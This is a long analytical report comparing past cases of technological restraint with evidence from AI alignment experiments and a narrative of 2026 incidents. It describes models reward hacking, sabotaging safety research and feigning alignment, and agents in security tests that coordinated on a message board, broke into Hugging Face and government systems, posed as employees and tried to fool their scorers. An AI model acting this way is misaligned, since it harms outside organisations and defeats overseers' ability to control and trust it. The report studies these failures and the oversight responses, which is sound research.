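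Leaded gasoline and CFCs are worth comparing because the same chemist, Thomas Midgley, introduced both. Five workers who made the gasoline additive died in New Jersey in 1924. At a government conference the next year, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Officials allowed sales to continue and called for more research, and the industry paid for most of it over the next forty years. The eventual phase-out also depended a lot on chance, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers began to fit in 1975 to reduce other pollutants.

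CFCs had been in use for over forty years when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated in 1974 that the chemicals would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Little more happened until 1985, when British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

Several things made the ozone case faster. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell the replacements. Voters understood the threat of skin cancer. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 it paid poorer countries to switch. It also let governments tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. They started with a promise to halve production and moved to a full phase-out within five years, as evidence accumulated and substitutes improved.

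Cheating was also hard to hide. In 2018 scientists sampling the air noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell again. Nobody can monitor biological weapons this way. The correction still came late enough that the ozone layer over Antarctica will probably not recover until the 2060s. Many of the replacement gases also turned out to warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

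### Learning from air crashes

Commercial aviation has the best long record of correction. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the worldwide chance that a passenger boarding a flight will die in an accident or attack.

| Period | Chance of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
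| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Flying became about 39 times safer in half a century, partly because engines and navigation improved and partly because airlines and regulators built a system for learning from mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told TWA's. In 1976 the government started a confidential system, run by NASA, through which anyone in aviation could report a near miss. Under international rules, crash investigators look for causes and do not assign blame, which gives people less reason to hide what they know.

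Aviation safety regulation can still fail. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the American regulator estimated that the model might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed it, but let it keep flying. A second 737 MAX crashed less than five months later, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

People could learn from aviation accidents because each one was terrible but limited, left wreckage to study, and involved an aircraft much like thousands of others. There were also enough accidents early on to teach them a lot.

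### What the record leaves out

These cases are a poor sample. Maas points out that people remember the weapons governments built but mostly forget the ones governments decided against, so they underestimate how often restraint happens. Chappidi and Singh (2026) note in *To Build or Not to Build?* that outsiders today can also see little of organisations' decisions not to build an AI system.

The historical record can make restraint look either rarer or more common than it was. Suppose, as an invented example, that people seriously considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 20 and dropped 80. If historians know about 90% of those built but only 10% of those dropped, they will count 18 built and 8 dropped, and conclude that people show restraint 31% of the time, when people in fact dropped 80%. But if 70 of the dropped technologies would never have worked, people refused only 10 of the 30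 that would have, or 33%. The two errors nearly cancel out in this example, but nobody knows how large either one is in the real record.

A technology that people have not needed yet can also look like one they have refused. AI Impacts acknowledges this about geoengineering. Global warming is not yet very costly, so it would be surprising if someone had already tried to cool the planet.

The European Environment Agency's cases have their own bias, since most were chosen from warnings that came true. The second volume tried to correct for this by examining 88 supposed false alarms, and concluded that only four were clear examples. But many of the others were still unsettled or had never led to regulation.

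### What the successes have in common

In most of the successful cases, the people who held back gave up little. The United States had other weapons, refrigerator makers had other gases, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead of edited. Restraint was also easier where a few organisations controlled something everybody else needed, such as research grants or chemical plants, and where outsiders could detect a breach. Maas adds that governments found it easier to drop projects that took a long time to build and earned nothing until they were finished. He thinks these features are weak or missing in AI.

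AI Impacts sees two further difficulties with AI. First, inspectors can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, but a data centre training a powerful model may look much like one updating a search engine. Second, the risk from most past technologies grew with the number of units, so limiting that number helped a lot even if a few countries went ahead. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, the degree of restraint achieved with nuclear power would not be enough.

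This list of conditions comes from about half a dozen cases, and the people who drew it up already knew how each one had ended. Leaded petrol also met several of the conditions. For years one American company sold nearly all of the additive, and engineers knew that alcohol would also stop engines knocking. Experts gave a clear warning within two years of the first sale, but Americans burned leaded petrol for another seventy years.

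## Experiments on whether AI training produces what designers intend

Midgley's additive did stop engines knocking, and the atomic bomb exploded much as the physicists had calculated. Developers of AI models can't count on a model working as intended, because they train its behaviour instead of writing it line by line. They either show the model examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and they reinforce whatever scores well. They then have to test the model to find out what it has learned.

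### Two ways to miss the target

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task the designer meant. In the best-known early example, from 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored about 20% higher than human players. The points left out what the designers cared about, as the reading test did in the school example.

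Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an AI system learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a coin in a game where the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program usually ran past it to the end. The scoring had been correct throughout training, so a better scoring rule would not have helped. Training on more varied levels did help, but designers can only vary the features they have thought of.

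Both examples involve small programs playing games. Uuk and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and others on language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. The researchers trained the models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Learning to game these tasks led some models to cheat in a worse way, by rewriting the program that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it. Two later experiments suggest that a narrow fault can also spread to unrelated behaviour.

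### Training on bad code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, by training it further on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help and the example answer was code with an undisclosed security flaw.

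The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. On a set of questions the researchers chose, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

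They ran three comparisons to find the cause:

- Models that learned from secure code did not change in this way, so coding practice alone was not responsible.
- Models that learned to stop refusing harmful requests did comply with them, but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models mostly went on refusing such requests.
- Models that learned from the same insecure code did not change in this way if the user had asked for it, for example for teaching.

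The third comparison is the most informative because the code was identical and only its apparent purpose differed. Betley and colleagues infer that the model learns the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content.

The effect also occurs with data other than code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 number sequences generated by a model instructed to be evil. They left those instructions out of the training data, but the sequences often contained numbers such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, especially to questions formatted like the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences from a misaligned model can cause misalignment even after researchers remove 34 numbers with bad associations. Developers therefore can't rely on reading the training data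 to find the problem.

Other teams have found emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, at rates of up to 40%. The effect is usually stronger in more capable models. Betley and colleagues saw almost none in weaker recent models and about 50% in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model.

Researchers had not expected any of this. Before publishing, the team gave some of them a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked them to rate how surprising each would be. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* quotes Owain Evans, a member of the team, as saying that they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler. He told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. The survey was small and the team ran it themselves, but the design was good because it prevented people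 from claiming afterwards that they had expected the results.

The meaning of the result is less clear. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the altered model's answers sound more human than GPT-4o's usually do. On this view, the training removed the model's polite manner, so it now talks as people sometimes do online. Similarly, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. Losing safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found the effect in a Qwen model that had never had any, though they warn against taking the exact rate too seriously. OpenAI researchers offer another explanation, based on a pattern of activity they found inside a model that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code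 strengthens this pattern, which then affects answers on other subjects.

Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that training can produce behaviour its designers did not intend, but much weaker evidence that it produces systems that work steadily against people.

### Learning to cheat

Developers sometimes accidentally reward AI models for cheating. In late 2025 Anthropic tested what else a model learns when this happens. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the company's researchers took a model pretrained on a large body of text, gave it hints about how to cheat, and then trained it by reward on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own work. In another version, the model learned about the cheats from invented documents instead.

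The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also developed harmful behaviours that nobody had trained into it. It began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to share its developers' aims. In one case it wrote, in the private reasoning before its answer, that its goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, and then told the user that it wanted to help people. Anthropic reported that when the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time by producing a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

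Anthropic then tried a standard fix, training the model further based on people's ratings of its answers. Afterward, the model behaved well in conversation but was still misaligned when it worked on code, so someone who tested it only by chatting would have thought the problem was fixed.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic has not released the model or its training tasks. Three teams have run similar experiments with models that anyone can download, and their results differ.

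In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute studied four models of different sizes. The models learned to cheat in most runs, but misalignment was uneven. In the runs where models had learned about the cheats from documents alone, the rate of bad behaviour averaged between 5.7% and 12.8% across six tests. Most of that came from one test, in which the model plays a trading assistant that can gain influence by falsely accusing a human colleague. In the run with the 12.8% average, the model made the false accusation 65% of the time, which accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points.

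Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found even less. They trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a wide range of programming tasks with loopholes. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, but both scored about zero on the same six tests, except for one that Kimi sometimes failed even before the training. Both models did become misaligned when trained on bad examples as Betley's team had done. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general character, perhaps because the tasks were so varied or because no documents had taught the models to think of cheating as a single trait. They also say their training may have been too short or badly tuned. One reader commented that several earlier attempts to produce the effect had failed and were never published.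 If so, the published results make the effect look more reliable than it is.

The most recent attempt, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), did find that misalignment rose as a model learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, so that the model could score well by cheating. Misalignment did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, including runs on a version of the problems without loopholes.

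Together, these experiments show that learning to cheat can make a model worse in unrelated ways, but often does not. Nobody can yet predict which will happen with a given model and set of tasks, and a developer would need to predict this to control the result.

### Simple changes that help

Anthropic also found that it could prevent most of the damage simply by telling the model during training that cheating was allowed. The model still cheated, but it became far less misaligned in other ways. Strict warnings against cheating produced the most misalignment. The likely reason is that a model that cheats against instructions learns to do what it has been told is wrong. This fits Betley's third comparison, in which training on insecure code did no harm if the user had asked for it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic now uses the method, called inoculation prompting, when training its Claude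 models, in case some cheating goes unnoticed.

Here too the replications are mixed but mostly encouraging. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculated models cheated but were about as well behaved afterwards as models that had never learned to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested whether the cheating itself would stop. Two small Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time in training, but almost never did after the researchers removed the sentence that had encouraged cheating. The British team saw no measurable benefit, but one member agreed in the comments that misalignment was too rare in their models, and the error bars too wide, to conclude much.

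Emergent misalignment from bad examples is also easier to prevent than the first reports suggested. Betley and colleagues cite work by OpenAI researchers in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. Training an affected model on a small number of harmless examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even when those examples were about a different subject.

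However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave the misalignment in place but hidden until something in the context triggers it. An example is the model that behaved well in conversation but badly when it worked on code.

Jose and Stastny found that tests can also mislead when they ask a model what it believes, because the answers were a poor guide to what later training would do to it. They wanted to inoculate a model against becoming misaligned when it learned to cheat, and to do so before training so that the protection would last through later training by other people. They had it read about 56,000 invented documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. This seemed to work. The model spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it became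 more misaligned than models that had not read the documents. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The same method did work when the documents taught the model a new association between reward hacking and certain ethical views. Jose and Stastny think the first attempt failed because it had to override a link between cheating and bad character that the model had already learned.

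### Using AI to fix AI

The best recent evidence for control comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic researchers and others published in August. The researchers set AI agents to work on ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking, inventing facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

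For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time. They could see one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours. Three to five public tests measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved. For example, raising a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 80% would achieve half the possible improvement. The overall score was a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by doing well on only one test.

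The best method for each of the ten faults also raised the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always to longer conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour. The methods largely preserved the models' performance in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it benefited from luck.

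In a further trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment test, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full training. This matters because people may one day have to rely on older AI systems to correct newer, more capable ones.

These methods reduced the faults but did not remove them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks, which is when Jose and Stastny's inoculation failed. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope that it would score higher by chance. A monitor caught these attempts, and none affected the reported methods, but the agents were not trying very hard to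 avoid detection.

The method also needs a fault that someone has already noticed and can measure, and until 2025 nobody had a test for emergent misalignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks, where people struggle to tell good work from bad. Even automated researchers that intend no harm could then make mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. The new study does not answer this objection, because it used faults deliberately chosen to be easy to check.

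### How good the evidence is

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties of AI systems that could lead to a loss of control. Some studies count towards more than one property. Three of the reviewers graded each study on construct validity (whether a test measures what it is meant to measure), content validity (whether it covers all of the property), and external validity (whether the result would hold in real use).

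| Property | Studies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (carrying out plans independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself to other computers | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing about itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible |
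| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |

A verdict of "weakly plausible" means that the evidence points towards the property but has serious weaknesses. No study earned the top grade for external validity. Only one was good enough overall to support a stronger verdict, and it found evidence against situational awareness.

The evidence is thinner than it appears in the table. The only study of goal misgeneralisation listed there is Betley and colleagues' original report on emergent misalignment. Uuk and colleagues doubt that it shows goal misgeneralisation, which Betley and colleagues also regard as different from emergent misalignment. The selection probably leans towards positive findings, because the reviewers favoured influential studies and striking results attract more attention than failures.

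The verdict also depends on how strictly the reviewers graded. Most of the properties would be speculative under stricter grading, while agency and strategic deception would be highly plausible under more generous grading. Deception is the only property that stays at least weakly plausible either way.

"Weakly plausible" does not mean "unlikely". Uuk and colleagues did not estimate what would happen if one system had several of these properties at once. The systems they assessed also date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict may not apply to today's more capable models.

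Newer experiments deal with some of these weaknesses. Anthropic's study, for example, used real training tasks but still tested for misalignment in invented situations. Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers could ever test the most dangerous properties realistically. A fully realistic test of whether a system can spread beyond its developer's computers would require giving it a real chance to do so.

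## Incidents with AI agents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly had chances to act outside the computers their developers had set aside for them, because tests that people believed were sealed off from the outside world were not. Companies, outside evaluators and governments have since published accounts of what the agents did.

### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a benchmark that measures how well AI systems can attack flawed software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. In July, OpenAI gave these tasks to tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI says in its technical report that it meant the agents to work in isolation and had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained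 to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The trouble began in training two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible, and the agent kept looking for a way to get the files. On 12 May, another agent left a note on a shared server asking whether other agents had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. A team at OpenAI noticed the activity around 26 May.

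On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the server. It replaced the server and fixed the weakness the agents had used. Those in charge of incident response did not yet realise how much the message board mattered, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

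The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two investigators to OpenAI, and a third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some became coordinators and handed out assignments. Others persuaded agents with little computing budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own results but give the other agents useful information.

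The agents were trying to get passing scores on impossible tasks. They soon worked out what the flags were, but expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag they had not earned. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the flags alone would have earned full marks. The agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier tests that would help them understand the scorer. METR thinks they attacked it mainly to find these records, not to steal answers. OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR's account better explains why agents that already had the flags kept searching, although the hundreds of agents may not all have had the same reason.

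On 11 July an agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 agents joined the attack. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined quickly. The agents reached the servers that ran Hugging Face's service and downloaded four private collections of code. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be linked to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

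Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to agents that had broken into its own research systems. The two companies compared evidence on 20 July and realised they were probably investigating the same attackers. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

### Other incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also found that its AI systems hacked into places they should not have.

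The UK's AI Security Institute ran security tests with safeguards switched off and counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026).

In Australia, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server. The government has begun a forensic investigation.

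OpenAI found more cases when it reviewed its records. Its agents had accessed the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Department of Commerce without permission, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*. They had also copied 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded to outside hosting sites. OpenAI could not warn those users because it had removed the information identifying them.

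In October, a research firm called Trajectory Labs gave agents a deliberately impossible task, to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation that runs the benchmark involved. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that Epoch AI noticed and set up a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages and made more than 200 attempts to reach the benchmark's private records. Some posed as employees. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

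### What went wrong

Without being asked, OpenAI's agents joined forces, attacked another company and falsified records of their own work. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined it partly because they expected it to help the group and partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some sacrificed their own chance of passing. This is the best evidence that the agents were pursuing goals nobody had given them.

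But nearly everything METR describes still helped raise the test score. When agents discussed falsifying records, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and METR saw no case where they were trying to fool people. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Even the agents' loyalty to one another plausibly came from their training, since OpenAI had taught its models to work in teams.

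OpenAI's training had also taught its agents to look for ways around obstacles. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, using a website that offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and received its reward. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that such behaviour had become more common as training went on. Experimenters had already seen models learn to cheat in small tests, but here the same kind of learning led to an attack on a real company.

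There is also a strong case that ordinary operator error was to blame. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta is suing OpenAI and has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's own report supports him on several points. Staff saw the message board in May and June, and could have stopped the run on 27 June. Many of the tasks were also faulty. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* adds that employees had warned OpenAI's leaders about weak security for years.

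Operator error does not explain why the agents took the opportunity. It also seems too convenient as a full explanation, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, a government institute and a small research firm all had similar surprises within a few months. More careful staff would have prevented some of these incidents, but probably not all.

OpenAI's own explanation is closer to Perrow's theory of normal accidents. The company blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in. Nobody had planned for a software server to become a meeting place, and the activity spread within hours, so the system had both features that Perrow thought dangerous. But in Perrow's theory, operators cannot understand what is happening in time, whereas OpenAI's staff had understood a good deal by 27 June.

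These incidents also differ from accidents with bombs or reactors because the agents were searching for gaps in the safeguards. Engineers who multiply the small chances of each safeguard failing by accident will therefore underestimate the risk from a persistent agent, which can keep trying each safeguard until one fails.

Operator error best explains why the agents still had the opportunity in July, after two months of warning signs, and their training best explains why they took it. The agents were misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they pursued a score OpenAI had set, but in ways OpenAI did not intend. Their behavior is much weaker evidence that they had lasting aims of their own.

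### How long people took to notice

People can correct course only after they know what has happened. Some accounts give the date a company found out about an incident and others give only the date it told somebody, so the dates below are for different stages.

| Incident | Began | Next known step | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board in OpenAI's training | 12 May | A team noticed, around 26 May | About 14 days |
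| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI linked it to its agents, 20 July | 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI told the government, 10 September | 84 days |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's models | April | Anthropic disclosed them, 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | Staff stopped the run | About 2 hours |

OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, too late to limit the damage there. Hugging Face's own staff stopped what remained of the attack. The earlier warnings were more useful, since a team at OpenAI had seen agents using the message board 55 days before the company made the connection. The information did not reach people who understood its importance and could act on it.

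The 84 days in the Australian case include the time OpenAI took to find the intrusion and the time it took to report it. During that period, the government could not check what the agent had done or protect the portal against another visit.

Detection was much faster in the September case. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until people intervened. If this claim, which no court has tested, is right, OpenAI had become far better at detection but still relied on people to stop the run, and they were slow to do so. Two hours is a long time for agents like those in July, which had built a busy message board in three hours.

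### Pauses, a shelved model and government action

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and shut down the research model. It then paused some of its training for two weeks and announced the pause on 18 August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold at that point, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted them on 28 August.

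The incident of 20 September led to a second pause, this time covering OpenAI's most capable models. That pause has also ended. On 23 October OpenAI said that training had resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause therefore lasted no more than eleven days, and the public learned about three weeks later that it had ended.

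In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is better evidence of restraint than a short pause, since OpenAI gave up a release that customers would have paid for. But it may only be a delay, because the company is already preparing GPT-6.2 Astra.

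The pauses did give OpenAI time to improve its defences. It had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, and repaired the flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, so other companies could fix it too. Toner and Danzig recommended this kind of defensive work. OpenAI says that its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

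Outsiders still cannot tell whether the repairs are good enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood said that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI replied that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes. In November OpenAI gave four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, access to some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo may study only the models and periods of training that it and OpenAI agree on in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material.

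Governments have mostly used voluntary agreements and existing law. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a legally non-binding accord at the White House that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that wants OpenAI to explain what happened in July.

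California went further and sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It is seeking penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each entity. If a court counted 80 violations, each entity could owe up to $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, though courts can count violations in other ways. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more.

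These responses only partly support the case for adaptive response. OpenAI did learn from the July attack, at some loss to itself. But in early July it had fixed the weakness that agents had used but had not dealt with their behaviour, and within two days the agents had set up a new message board. Another agent got out in September despite the larger security effort in August. The most effective correction came after harm to another company, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. That was tolerable only because people could repair the damage. One of METR's investigators, writing a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

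### What incident reports cannot show

The published totals differ because they count different things. By mid-November, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents. California says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) counts the organisations OpenAI had notified by 26 September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

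"Losing control" also covers a wide range of cases. A case that staff could end by switching off the agent, like the deleted database, could count as losing control under the EU's Code of Practice but not under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) says that OpenAI considers the attack on Hugging Face the most severe case it has found, and even in that case people regained control within days.

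Of these totals, only the British figures include the number of runs, which is needed to calculate a rate. Eighty failures would be alarming in a thousand runs but might not be in a hundred million. The British figure is ten runs out of 122, or 8.2%, though with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5% to 14%. That rate applies to security tests with the safeguards off, and ordinary users rarely ask an agent to attack anything.

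OpenAI estimates that its agents are more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems during ExploitGym when they have the instructions and software that customers get. The estimate is preliminary and OpenAI's own, but it suggests that the agents' behaviour in July is a poor guide to normal use. Even a low rate can produce many incidents, though. If an agent misbehaved in one test in 100 and normal conditions made this 100 times rarer, a million ordinary runs would still produce about 100 incidents. The safeguards in the customer version also do little to reduce the risk before release, when developers test their most capable models without them.

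More reports do not necessarily mean that agents are behaving worse. OpenAI found many of its incidents only because it began searching about 50 petabytes of old records after July. Companies that have not searched as hard will have less to report and may look safer.

Most of the evidence also comes from the companies. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but its investigators had only six days on the premises. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, which excluded the events of May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without disclosing it. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records to read, so they had to give much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in that analysis but could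 not rule them out.

People inside a company may also have reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* reports that OpenAI disputes this, saying the three broke clear rules on confidential information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Either way, the case could make other employees more cautious about talking to outside investigators.

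The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation should establish which training runs led to the behaviour, whether the developer's remedies address the causes, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI has begun to answer the first question for its own training. The last may be the most important for judging future risk, and investigators cannot answer it from a record of past incidents.

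## Expert forecasts and surveys about losing control

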